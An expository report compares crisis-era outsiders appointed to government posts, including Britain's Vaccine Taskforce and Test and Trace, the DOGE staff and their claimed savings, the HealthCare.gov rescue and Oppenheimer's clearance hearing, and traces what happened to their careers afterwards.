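Bingham was still criticised because her husband was a Treasury minister, she had been at university with Johnson, and there had been no open selection for her post. She replied that she had never been political and was not very close to the prime minister. In November 2020 the Sunday Times reported that she had shown American investors a list of vaccines the taskforce was following, and that the taskforce had spent about £670,000 on public relations consultants. The government answered that most of the information was already public. Bingham in turn criticised the National Audit Office, which began examining the taskforce in the summer of 2020, before the taskforce had signed any contracts. She told the auditors that they lacked specialist skills and had distracted her staff at a crucial time.

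### The volunteers who looked for masks

Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and senior adviser, recruited very different outsiders in March 2020, when American hospitals were running out of masks, gloves and gowns. They were volunteers from investment and consulting firms, many in their twenties, who were brought in to help FEMA find more supplies. According to a complaint to Congress that the Washington Post described that May, none of the volunteers looking for protective equipment had significant experience of health care, purchasing or supply chains. The complaint came from one of them, Max Kennedy Jr., a 26-year-old grandson of Robert F. Kennedy, who had expected to assist a professional team but found that the team consisted of volunteers.

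They worked on their own laptops and wrote to factories from personal email accounts, so some suppliers doubted that they represented the government. The New York Times reported that they had instructions to prioritise tips from the president's political allies. They also passed on an offer of ventilators from an engineer in California. New York State ordered 1,450 from him for $69 million, and none arrived.

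The volunteers who searched for masks could do little that FEMA's own staff could not. Bingham could phone a BioNTech executive who already trusted her, while a young analyst from a private equity firm had to persuade strangers in a market full of fraud. Demand was enormous worldwide, and experienced buyers struggled too. Kushner called the volunteers patriots and said the effort had found tens of millions of masks in record time. They had no power to sign contracts, so they gained a few weeks of access rather than senior roles.

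### Dido Harding and the High Court

Dido Harding told the inquiry that Johnson phoned her on 5 May 2020, the day Hancock approached Bingham, and asked her to lead what became NHS Test and Trace. The new service was to test people in England for the virus and trace those they might have infected. Harding had been chief executive of the telephone company TalkTalk and now chaired NHS Improvement, which oversaw hospitals. She was a Conservative peer married to a Conservative MP. She was less of an outsider to the health service than Bingham was to government, but she had no background in laboratory testing or infectious disease. She saw the job as an operational one, to expand a service very quickly.

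Testing capacity grew from about 100,000 a day in early May to 500,000 by the end of October, but tracing was often slow and many people did not isolate. The budget reached £37 billion, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Module 7 hears asymptomatic spread of Covid not taken seriously enough* (2025), though the service spent much less than its allowance in the first year.

Some of Test and Trace's weaknesses predated Harding, and others were outside her control. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) published its report on testing and tracing on 19 November. According to Hits Radio's summary, *UK Covid Inquiry*, Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but too little coordinated laboratory capacity, and it stopped widespread community testing by March. Later, people who had to isolate received too little money and practical help. Harding's task was also harder than Bingham's. The taskforce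 had to make good deals with a few companies, whereas Test and Trace depended every day on the behaviour of millions of people. A public health expert might well have struggled too, but would have had less to learn.

In August 2020 Hancock made Harding interim chair of a new public health body, the National Institute for Health Protection. The next month he appointed Mike Coupe, a former supermarket chief executive and former colleague of Harding's, as director of testing. Two campaigning groups, the Good Law Project and the Runnymede Trust, challenged both appointments in court, along with Harding's earlier appointment at Test and Trace. They argued that filling unpaid posts without open competition discriminated against people outside a narrow circle, and that Coupe's appointment gave the appearance of bias (Slarks, Milford and Blake, 2022).

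The High Court decided the case on 15 February 2022. According to Linklaters' *No carte blanche for public interest groups*, the discrimination claim failed because the judges did not accept that the government had a general policy of making such appointments without competition, and the bias claim also failed. The Law Gazette reported that the Good Law Project had no standing to bring the challenge. The Runnymede Trust won on one point. The judges declared that Hancock had not considered the effect on equality, as public bodies must, when he decided how to fill the two later posts. They wrote that they had "no evidence from anyone saying exactly what was done to comply", as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Court finds Matt Hancock broke equality rules during pandemic*.

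The declaration did not cover Harding's job at Test and Trace. The Good Law Project pointed out that, in another paragraph of the judgment, the court also found fault with Johnson's process for that appointment. The court did not decide whether Harding or Coupe was suitable for the work.

Ministers could fairly cite urgency in May 2020, when they also appointed Bingham without open competition. That justification was weaker by August, because they had had three months to plan for a new institution and could at least have advertised the post.

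## What did DOGE show about putting young technologists into government?

The volunteers who looked for masks in 2020 had little power, even though the president's son-in-law backed them. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office in January 2025. It brought in another group of outsiders, many of them young and from technology or finance, and within weeks some of them could read the government's payment records and personnel files. There was no war, crash or epidemic. Elon Musk, the businessman who led the effort, said the country would go bankrupt unless it cut spending, but the federal debt had been growing for decades. DOGE's authority came mainly from Trump's support.

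### A new name for an old office

Only Congress can create a real department, so Trump took over the US Digital Service, an existing office of technologists who improved government websites and software. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), renamed it the US DOGE Service. He also set up a temporary organisation inside it under section 3161, the law the Pentagon had used to staff the occupation of Iraq. The temporary organisation was due to end on 4 July 2026.

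The order required each agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four people within 30 days, typically a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. Agencies also had to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems. The stated purpose was to modernise technology, but further orders that February gave DOGE a role in cutting staff, regulations, contracts and grants.

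GAO identified 206 people who worked on DOGE from posts in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026. At least 27, including Musk, were temporary special government employees. Musk was a senior White House adviser with no post in the DOGE Service, though Trump called him the leader of the whole effort. Amy Gleason, a health technology executive, became the service's acting head in February 2025, but the president's budget director later told Congress that Musk's longtime lieutenant Steve Davis had led it.

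### Who joined

The very young engineers who made DOGE famous were a minority of its staff. By June 2025 ProPublica had identified 109 staff, of whom 28 were under 30 and 36 were 40 or older. They included 29 executives, 28 engineers, 16 investors and 12 people with legal backgrounds. At least 38 had worked for Musk's companies, and only 21 had held a government job before.

The table lists some of the younger members, with their ages and backgrounds from ProPublica's *Elon Musk's Demolition Crew*.

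| Name and age | Before DOGE | Work in government |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Coristine, 19 | University student, former intern at Musk's company Neuralink | "Expert" at the personnel agency, OPM, with links to eight other agencies |
| Akash Bobba, 21 | Recent graduate, former intern at Meta and Palantir | "Expert" at OPM, reportedly with access to internal databases |
| Ethan Shaotran, 22 | Harvard student who founded a scheduling start-up | General Services Administration (GSA), Social Security and others |
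| Luke Farritor, 23 | Computer science student, former SpaceX intern | Engineer in the health secretary's office, with links to nine other agencies |
| Gavin Kliger, 25 | Software engineer at Databricks | Senior adviser at OPM, also active at the foreign aid agency, USAID |
| Marko Elez, 25 | Engineer at SpaceX and X | Treasury payment systems |

Some of the young technologists at DOGE were clearly talented. In 2023 Farritor had used machine learning to find the first readable word inside an unopened Roman scroll burned by Vesuvius. But being skilled with software did not mean they knew which grants or contracts the government needed. Isidor Rabi had also recruited people he knew in 1940, but they were physicists hired to work in their own field.

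A few young DOGE members got senior posts. Jeremy Lewin, a 28-year-old lawyer, became acting director of foreign assistance at the State Department. Thomas Shedd, a Tesla engineer who was also 28, ran the GSA office that helps other agencies with technology. Most of the others had vague titles such as "expert" or "adviser". Coristine was reportedly a senior adviser at both the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (Fortune, 2025). By comparison, Norman Ramsey had a doctorate and nearly two years' experience of radar when he advised the secretary of war at 26 or 27.

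### Power through computer systems

Most federal agencies approve their own payments and send them to a Treasury bureau, which processes them and passes them to the Federal Reserve. A person with access to the bureau's systems can therefore see spending across the government without holding a senior post in any of those agencies. One of the Treasury team's projects was to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review.

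GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found that one employee on the team could view, copy and print data in three of these systems. The bureau also accidentally let this employee change and delete data in one of them, though GAO found no sign that anyone had done so. The employee sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without permission. GAO did not name the employee, but one of the two team members it described left on 6 February, after 16 days. Elez reportedly resigned that day, after The Wall Street Journal linked him to an account that had posted racist comments. The bureau was partly to blame, because it had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls that GAO checked.

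The new administration set up a system at OPM for emailing the entire federal workforce. In late January 2025 it used the system to offer employees several months' pay if they agreed to resign. Such an offer would normally have gone through each agency's own managers.

DOGE staff affected individual programmes most directly by ending grants. Justin Fox, 27, had been an analyst at an investment bank, and Nate Cavanaugh, 28, had founded two companies. Both were employees of DOGE and GSA, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026). Neither had a post at the National Endowment for the Humanities, but they took a leading part in ending more than 1,400 of its grants in the first three days of April 2025.

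Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations broke the law that governs the endowment and violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. She also found that DOGE had no authority to direct the cuts, and criticised its use of ChatGPT to choose them, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). Fox and Cavanaugh were able to stop about $100 million of grants, and it took the grantees a year to establish in court that the two had no legal authority to do so.

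### What DOGE saved

Musk first promised to save $2 trillion, which is about what the government commits to all its contracts, grants and leases in a year. By April 2025 he had lowered the figure to $150 billion. DOGE's website, the "Wall of Receipts", eventually claimed $215 billion, including $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) examined the $110 billion and found that much of it was wrong or impossible to check.

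DOGE said it calculated the savings from cancelling a contract by taking the contract's maximum value and subtracting what the agency had committed so far. If an agency could spend up to $100 million on a contract and had committed $40 million, DOGE would count $60 million in savings. But the agency might never have spent the remaining $60 million, it may owe the contractor compensation, and it may have to pay someone else to do the work.

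DOGE used even this method for only 27.5% of the contract savings it claimed. Another $27.4 billion of the claimed savings came from contracts that agencies had not terminated, though they had reduced some. For 96% of the grant savings, DOGE gave too little information for GAO to check the calculation.

GAO examined 21 contracts and found that agencies had released $77.8 million they had previously committed. DOGE had claimed savings of about $5.7 billion on just two of them. It claimed $1.7 billion on a contract for computer support at military hospitals and clinics. DOGE had agreed to leave that contract alone after defence officials explained the work, but the saving stayed on its website. DOGE claimed $4 billion on the other, a ten-year contract, because the Air Force had lowered its maximum value by $3.75 billion. An Air Force official said the service could raise the limit again if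 it needed to.

In a third case, DOGE claimed more than $28 million in savings from cuts to a contract for financial software. The Air Force later gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract for the same work, without competition.

DOGE also missed some savings, claiming none for an old COVID-19 testing contract from which the health department recovered about $50 million. GAO did not choose the 21 contracts to represent the whole list, so they cannot be used to estimate DOGE's total savings, but they do suggest that the total is far below what DOGE claimed.

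### Fewer employees

The drop in staff is much easier to measure. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) found that nearly 378,000 people left 22 large agencies during 2025, while about 127,000 joined. The agencies lost more than 11% of their staff overall, and the Education Department lost over 45%.

About 83% of those who left retired or resigned voluntarily, according to Columbia Gorge News, including some 129,000 who accepted the offer to resign. Some of these decisions were not fully voluntary, because many employees expected to lose their jobs anyway. DOGE shared responsibility for the cuts with the president, OPM and the agencies' own leaders.

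Some agencies quickly regretted their cuts. In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed staff at the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. The full extent of rehiring is unclear because GAO's total of 127,000 hires does not separate new recruits from people returning to jobs they had lost. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposed the cuts, called them the largest in a single year since demobilisation after the Second World War, excluding the routine departure of temporary census workers.

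### Courts and auditors on data

In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE see Social Security records while a lawsuit over them continued. Lower courts have since been less favourable to DOGE. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that OPM had broken the law by giving DOGE millions of personnel records, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), which was written for a group on the winning side. The judge has not yet decided on a remedy. The plaintiffs want the government to delete any copies of the records that DOGE staff still have, according to *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (Federal News Network, 2026).

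In Maryland, another judge has allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence on whether DOGE disobeyed her orders to stop using Social Security data, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

Auditors have struggled to find out what DOGE staff saw. In September 2026 GAO reported that four agencies had given their DOGE teams access to more than 23 systems, but the agencies did not provide enough information to show how much access each person had. Two other agencies did not answer any of GAO's questions about access. The Treasury had still not carried out any of the improvements GAO recommended in April.

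At least one widely reported allegation remains unproven. An employee of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, told Congress that DOGE staff had unlawfully entered the board's systems in March 2025. GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff used those systems between mid-April and late July, but it did not examine March. The board's inspector general is investigating the allegation.

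### Was inexperience the problem?

Supporters thought the outsiders' lack of government experience was an advantage. A White House official told ProPublica that they were what the government needed after "decades of stagnant bureaucrats". Fortune (2025) reported that the conservative activist Charlie Kirk celebrated the "young guns".

DOGE had a reasonable case that government technology was outdated. The Office of Personnel Management was still processing federal retirement applications on paper in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. DOGE publicised this, and Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, volunteered to help put the process online. DOGE also moved fast, with people in most major agencies before an ordinary recruit could have completed the hiring process.

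Critics argued that DOGE had neglected basic checks in order to move quickly. Pigman (2025), in *Elon Musk's young engineers pose 'the single greatest insider threat risk'*, reported that security experts worried about giving unvetted and inexperienced people such wide access. The White House said DOGE staff had appropriate clearances. ProPublica found that a 25-year-old engineer had helped to shrink the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau while owning up to $715,000 of shares in companies it regulated. Ethics lawyers had warned him not to do anything that could raise the shares' value. The White House replied that he had not managed the bureau's layoffs.

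Faith Williams, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said DOGE's outsiders lacked experience "in the methods used to uncover waste and inefficiency", though she did not object to outsiders in general. The military hospitals contract supports her view, because DOGE changed its mind once officials had explained the work. Alain Enthoven's analysts were also young civilians who overruled more experienced people, but they gave the armed services drafts to criticise before McNamara decided. DOGE often acted before inviting criticism, and its mistakes then came out in court or in the press.

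Youth alone probably explains little. Musk, who promised $2 trillion in cuts, was in his fifties, and senior people set the young staff's targets and deadlines.

### The HealthCare.gov rescue

The office that became DOGE grew out of an earlier attempt to bring technologists into government. On 1 October 2013 the Obama administration opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people could buy health insurance under a new law. It failed almost at once, and only six people enrolled on the first day.

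The White House put Jeffrey Zients, a businessman and former acting budget director, in charge of repairs. Todd Park, the government's chief technology officer, helped recruit a small group of outside engineers. The best known was Mikey Dickerson, who took leave from Google, where he kept large websites running.

The engineers worked alongside health officials and the contractors who had built the site. They measured where it was slow and how often it failed, then fixed the worst faults first. Everyone met daily to report problems, and Dickerson insisted that the people who knew most about a fault speak, whatever their rank. By 1 December the site could handle 50,000 users at once. By the following spring, about 8 million people had signed up for insurance through the federal and state marketplaces. In August 2014 the administration created the US Digital Service to do similar work elsewhere,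 with Dickerson as its head.

Personal and political connections helped in both cases. Dickerson had worked on Obama's 2012 campaign, just as many DOGE staff had worked for Musk. But Dickerson's job at Google was much like his government job, whereas Fox and Cavanaugh had no evident background in judging humanities research.

The mandates were also very different. Zients's team had one broken system to repair, and anyone could see whether it worked, while DOGE had a role in almost every part of domestic government and published its own account of its success. Cooperation was much easier in 2013 because officials wanted the website fixed as much as the engineers did. Many of the people DOGE dealt with expected it to abolish their programmes or jobs, so even a tactful team would have met resistance.

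The older technologists did not stay long under DOGE. In February 2025, 21 members of the former US Digital Service resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or dismantle public services. GAO counted 127 people who had worked as digital experts or consultants at the DOGE Service since Trump's inauguration, of whom only 20 remained by mid-January 2026.

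## What happens to crisis-era outsiders when the emergency ends?

By the end of January 2026, at least 128 of the 206 people GAO traced to DOGE posts in the Executive Office of the President had left those posts. Most outsiders in the earlier crises also left government within a few years. Some joined permanent institutions. Others went back to their professions and advised the government part-time, or returned to government years later in a higher post. Governments forced a few out, sometimes because of the advice they had given.

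These cases are not representative. Thousands of people from the Radiation Laboratory, the bank rescue and Test and Trace went home and left little public record. The careers that historians and reporters have followed therefore make crisis service look more rewarding than it usually was.

### Closing the wartime research agency

OSRD was always going to end with the war, and the Army and Navy worried about losing its scientists. According to National Academies Press' *The Postwar Organization of Science*, the services called 40 senior officers to a conference on the problem in April 1944. A committee they set up recommended a permanent, independent research board as a way of "keeping the country's outstanding scientists interested in military research". Congress seemed likely to act slowly, so the services asked the National Academy of Sciences to run a temporary board. Karl Compton, one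 of the founders of the NDRC, became its chairman.

The services wanted to keep the scientists but disagreed about who should control them. The Army feared that an independent agency would take away its authority over its own weapons. Some Navy officers thought the Academy was too conservative and had too many older men. The president's budget director objected to a private body directing weapons research, and in March 1945 Roosevelt barred the services from funding it. By then the planned successor had spent almost a year in committees and hearings, whereas Roosevelt had approved Bush's original proposal at a single meeting.

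Some people at OSRD wanted it to continue, but Bush overruled them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, because he hoped closing it would make the need for a peacetime science agency more obvious. Its contracts went to the Office of Naval Research, the National Institutes of Health and the Atomic Energy Commission. The National Science Foundation, created by Congress in 1950, eventually took on some of the work. Truman's *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (1947) ended what was left of the agency on 31 December 1947. Two of the laboratories it funded, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and Caltech's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, still operate, as Gross and Sampat point out.

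Bush stayed in government at first, becoming chairman of the new Research and Development Board in September 1947. Truman's *Letter to Dr. Vannevar Bush Upon His Appointment as Chairman* (1947) presented the job as a continuation of his wartime work, but he had much less power than he had running OSRD, because the board could only try to coordinate what the armed services were already doing. He left after about a year.

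In *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, Owens (1994) found that Bush was disappointed by the uncontrolled growth of military research after the war and by the failure of civilian oversight. Owens traced this failure to the methods that had let Bush mobilise scientists so quickly.

### After the patron leaves

McNamara left the Pentagon in February 1968, and Enthoven followed in January 1969. President Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, let the armed services draft their own force plans within budget limits he set. The systems analysts, who had written the first draft under McNamara, now mostly reviewed the services' plans. In 1973 their office got a new name and no longer had an assistant secretary at its head.

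The civilian analysts were also no longer the only people who could produce a cost-effectiveness study. By then the military services had plenty of analysts of their own, so a secretary who disliked the civilians' answer could ask for another. Enthoven went to the manufacturer Litton Industries and then to Stanford, where he became a leading health economist. Hitch had already left for the University of California and was its president from 1968 to 1975.

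Britain's Vaccine Taskforce declined faster. Bingham went back to her investment firm at the end of 2020, as planned, and the taskforce lost her direct line to the prime minister. Her deputy, Clive Dix, chaired it for a few months. The government moved the taskforce closer to the health department in 2021 and broke it up in 2022. The UK Health Security Agency took over buying vaccines, and the Office for Life Sciences took over relations with industry.

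Some of this was sensible, because Britain had more vaccine than it needed by then and buying boosters is closer to ordinary procurement. But the government lost people who knew how to make deals with vaccine companies quickly. In a lecture at Oxford in November 2021, Bingham complained that Whitehall had too few people with scientific or industrial experience and was too afraid of risk.

President-elect Biden's team asked Moncef Slaoui, whom the Trump administration had hired, to resign in January 2021, and he agreed to stay for about a month to help with the handover. He had already said that he would leave once the first vaccines and treatments were authorised, so he probably lost only a few months. General Perna, a career officer, stayed longer. But a career post and success in the crisis did not permanently protect Peter Marks, the FDA official who had named Operation Warp Speed. He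 resigned under pressure in March 2025 after falling out with a new health secretary over vaccines.

### Going home but staying on call

The wartime physicists returned most easily, because universities had kept places for them or were eager to hire them. Norman Ramsey became a professor at Harvard in 1947, served as NATO's first science adviser a decade later, and won a Nobel Prize in 1989. Rabi went back to Columbia and Zacharias to MIT. All three worked for the government for a few months or a few days a month, kept their security clearances, and could refuse projects they thought were badly designed.

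This kind of influence depended on someone in office wanting the advice. Holbrow found that the summer studies flourished while their leaders had the attention of the president and other important decision makers. R. V. Jones learned the same in Britain. He became a professor at Aberdeen in 1946, and after Churchill returned to power, he brought Jones back in 1952 to run scientific intelligence. Jones found he had much less authority than in wartime, and he returned to Aberdeen within about two years.

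JASON, the physicists' group that York had helped to pay for, lasted longer because more than one office valued it. In 2002 ARPA's successor, DARPA, stopped sponsoring JASON after the group refused to admit members DARPA had proposed, and another Pentagon office took over. When the Pentagon cancelled that arrangement in 2019, the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons became the sponsor.

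### Coming back at a higher level

A smaller group used a crisis job as the first step toward a much bigger one.

| Name | Early post | In between | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Brown | Head of Pentagon research, 1961 | Secretary of the Air Force, president of Caltech | Defense secretary, 1977 |
| Henry Rowen | Pentagon policy planner, 1961 | President of RAND, Stanford professor | Chairman of the National Intelligence Council, 1981 |
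| Neel Kashkari | Interim head of TARP, 2008 | Investment firm Pimco, candidate for governor of California | President of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2016 |
| Brian Deese | Aide on the car company rescues, 2009 | Other White House posts, investment firm BlackRock | Director of the National Economic Council, 2021 |
| Jeffrey Zients | Head of the HealthCare.gov repairs, 2013 | Director of the National Economic Council, business | White House COVID-19 coordinator, 2021, and chief of staff, 2023 |

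Kashkari waited seven years, Deese twelve and Brown sixteen. In that time, Brown ran the Air Force and a university, and Deese helped negotiate the Paris climate agreement. The early job gave all three a reputation and access to people who later made appointments, but they still needed a good deal of ordinary experience. Even so, they were young for such senior posts. Kashkari and Deese were both 42 when they got them, and Brown was 49.

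People who had worked for an organisation with a poor record could still return to government. Meghan O'Sullivan, one of Paul Bremer's aides in Baghdad, soon helped run Iraq policy at the White House. Simone Ledeen, whose appointment to the occupation's budget office had caused much argument, became the Pentagon official responsible for the Middle East in 2020. Both came back under Republican presidents. Elizabeth Warren returned by winning a Senate seat in 2012.

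Dido Harding tried and failed to move from an emergency appointment to a permanent post. In 2021 she applied in an open competition to become chief executive of NHS England, but the job went to Amanda Pritchard, an experienced health service manager. Harding's connections and her year at Test and Trace helped her less under the normal appointment procedure.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee in 1947. In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs used on Japan. In January 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

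That advice made Oppenheimer enemies, including Lewis Strauss and Edward Teller. Buser writes in *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* that Oppenheimer's support for international mediation of atomic research also brought him into conflict with officials and officers. The Air Force also resented him for contributing to Project Vista and favouring a large air defence network, both of which its leaders had opposed.

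The case against Oppenheimer relied heavily on older facts. He had many communist friends and relatives in the 1930s, which the Army knew when it put him in charge of Los Alamos. He had also lied to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The commission, which Strauss now chaired, suspended his clearance in December 1953. He could have resigned quietly as a consultant, but he asked for a hearing.

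Oppenheimer's security hearing took place in April and May 1954. He was at a disadvantage because the FBI listened to his telephone calls with his lawyers and sent transcripts to the Atomic Energy Commission, according to Atomic Archive's *The Red Scare*. AIP's *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025) explains that one of the stranger charges was that he was open to "coercion". Part of the evidence was that another physicist, Edward Condon, had pressed him to soften his public criticism of a former student. The hearing board voted two to one against him, and the commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, the day before his consulting contract expired.

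Rabi had told the board that none of this was necessary, because "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." He was right that advisers have little power. But removing Oppenheimer's clearance, unlike simply ignoring him, meant that officials who still wanted his opinion could no longer lawfully show him what he needed to see, because nearly every important document and meeting on nuclear weapons was secret.

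Oppenheimer never regained his official influence after his 1954 security hearing. Linder (2020), in *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)*, emphasises that Oppenheimer was convicted of no crime and lost only his clearance. He also remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. President Johnson gave him the Atomic Energy Commission's Enrico Fermi Award in 1963, and the energy secretary formally cancelled the 1954 decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

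Opposing the hydrogen bomb did not by itself end a career. Rabi opposed it at least as strongly as Oppenheimer did, and Conant, who also signed the 1949 advice against it, became ambassador to West Germany. Oppenheimer was more exposed because his opponents could use his political past against him and because one of them now ran the agency that controlled his clearance.

### The end of the President's Science Advisory Committee

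The committee Eisenhower brought into the White House after Sputnik lasted until 1973. *Advice and Dissent*, a book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes its main purpose as giving the president and his budget office independent advice that could counter self-serving recommendations from the agencies. Several hundred scientists served on its panels. The committee also argued for more spending on science, which made it easier to dismiss as another interest group.

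Its relations with Nixon began to deteriorate in 1969, when several current and former members publicly criticised his plan for a missile defence system. The following year Richard Garwin, a member who had led a confidential review of the government's supersonic airliner, told Congress that the aircraft was a bad investment. Congress stopped funding it in 1971. Garwin said he had used only public information and spoken as a private citizen, but Nixon's aides considered his testimony disloyal.

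Both sides had a point. A president will not ask for frank advice from people who may campaign against his decision, and scientists give up a great deal for a part-time post if they must stay silent about everything they advise on.

On 26 January 1973, less than a week after Nixon's second term began, the White House announced that it would disband the committee and abolish the science adviser's post and office. Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* reported that some of the adviser's duties would go to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation. In *In War and Peace*, Stever (2002) recalled that the White House was determined to get rid of "its entire science apparatus".

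Nixon could do this with little immediate harm because the departments now employed many more scientists than in 1957, but he lost advice from people outside those departments. In August 1974 the National Academy of Sciences told President Ford's counsel that most knowledgeable people considered the new arrangements insufficient, according to a letter in the Ford Library (1974). Congress restored a White House science office in 1976, and Stever became its first director.

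### Where DOGE's people went

DOGE stopped working as a central body well before its legal end. Musk left in May 2025, when his 130 days as a special government employee were up. That November Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, said that DOGE "doesn't exist", then explained that it lacked "centralized leadership" but that its principles were still alive. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) reported that DOGE's list of savings had not changed since 1 January 2026 and that the White House planned no closing report.

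The temporary organisation expired on 4 July. The US DOGE Service, the permanent office that contained it, still exists on paper, and the White House asked for $35 million in April to run it. Amy Gleason, its acting head, said in June that it was largely continuing the work of the old Digital Service. But in *DOGE vs. Civic Tech*, which compares DOGE with the technologists it displaced, the public policy professor Moynihan (2026) concluded in September that the office appeared inactive.

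Nearly two dozen people whom DOGE had hired or vetted were still in government in July 2026, according to a Washington Post analysis carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026). Jeremy Lewin was directing foreign assistance at the State Department. Joe Gebbia was running the National Design Studio, a White House office of about 100 people that redesigns government websites. Edward Coristine was its chief engineer. Gleason had taken charge of a health technology office at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) had reported that other DOGE staff had become employees of the health department.

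About as many had gone into business. Raw Story's *Musk's swamp-drainers told to brace for reckoning* (2026), summarising a later Post analysis, put the number at roughly two dozen founders, executives and large shareholders in start-ups that needed government contracts or approvals. Companies founded or backed by DOGE alumni had raised at least half a billion dollars.

The best-known example is Cathedral, which plans to sell AI tools for cyber operations to the American military. Former DOGE staffers Gavin Kliger, Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein founded it, and investors put in $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, according to Dunya News' *Ex-DOGE staff launch AI military cyber startup valued at $1.4 billion* (2026). Kliger was the Pentagon's chief data officer until April 2026 and was raising money by May. Pentagon rules bar senior employees from seeking government contracts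 for up to two years after they leave, but an ethics campaigner told the Post that raising money probably falls into a grey area.

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who had cancelled the humanities grants, started a company called Special. Nextgov's *Former DOGE duo launches AI company* (2026) reported that the company is buying service businesses, beginning with health care, to automate their manual work.

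The physicists of 1945 also profited from what they had learned in government, through consulting fees and research contracts, but most went back to jobs that did not depend on who was president. Some DOGE founders are in a weaker position. Before the November 2026 elections, investors advised some of them to avoid appearing improper or too partisan, in case Democrats won control of Congress and began investigations.

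### Whose influence lasted?

A permanent institution protects the work better than it protects the people who began it. Carroll Wilson resigned as general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1950 because he had no confidence in its new chairman, but the commission lasted another 25 years. Even the work is not always safe, as the Digital Service survived Trump's first term but became DOGE at the start of his second.

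Outsiders who depend on a patron are even less secure. Enthoven's office lost much of its power within a year or two of McNamara's departure, and Slaoui lost his job when Trump left office. Lewin, Gebbia and Coristine have not yet faced a change of president, so it is too early to say that they have a permanent place in government.

A good reputation in both parties helped some people keep serving in government. Brown worked for Kennedy and Johnson, joined the arms control talks with the Soviet Union under Nixon, and then ran the Pentagon for Carter. Rowen served Kennedy, Reagan and the first President Bush. Deese and Zients had to wait for another Democratic president. Kashkari didn't need a White House appointment, because a regional Federal Reserve bank's directors choose its president, with the Federal Reserve Board's approval.

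Having a profession to return to was probably the most useful protection, since it let people disagree with officials without risking their livelihood. Oppenheimer lost his influence, but his profession let him continue his career as a scientist. The effect of a profession is hard to separate from that of other advantages, because the people with the strongest professional standing often also had friends in both parties and more than one patron. Rabi, who never took a full-time government job, had all these advantages. He opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, defended Oppenheimer in 1954, and in 1957 urged Eisenhower at the White House to appoint a science adviser.

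## What preparation did the successful outsiders have?

Outsiders who gained influence in a crisis, and those who kept it afterward, usually had several advantages at once, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. The table compares ten people, including two whose work went badly, Jay Hallen and Nate Cavanaugh. Biographies rarely mention security clearances, so the table uses earlier secret work as a rough guide to who already had one.

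| Name, age and post | Years of relevant work | Earlier contact with government | Patron | Ready plan or method | Earlier secret work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush, 50, head of the NDRC | Over 20 | Chaired NACA | Harry Hopkins | One-page proposal | Probably | Built the wartime research system |
| Norman Ramsey, 26 or 27, adviser to the secretary of war | About 2 on radar | None before the war | Isidor Rabi | Knowledge of radar | Yes | Became chief scientist on Tinian |
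| Herbert York, 37, head of Pentagon research | 15 | Advised the Air Force and Army | Ernest Lawrence, then James Killian | None | Yes | Kept the post until 1961 |
| Alain Enthoven, 30, head of systems analysis | About 5 | Under a year at the Pentagon | Charles Hitch | Systems analysis | Yes | Changed how the Pentagon chose weapons |
| Neel Kashkari, 35, interim head of TARP | 2 at the Treasury, after banking | Treasury aide | Henry Paulson | Co-wrote the bank rescue plan | Not known | Invested over $150 billion in seven weeks |
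| Brian Deese, 31, aide on the car company rescues | Several in economic policy | Worked for Obama's campaign | Gene Sperling | None | Not known | Helped persuade Obama to save Chrysler |
| Moncef Slaoui, 60, chief adviser to Operation Warp Speed | About 30 | No government job | None known | Used a plan by officials | Not known | Vaccinations began within seven months |
| Kate Bingham, 54, chair of the Vaccine Taskforce | About 30 | A month on its expert board | Patrick Vallance | An investor's way of spreading risk | Not known | Britain began vaccinating six days before the United States |
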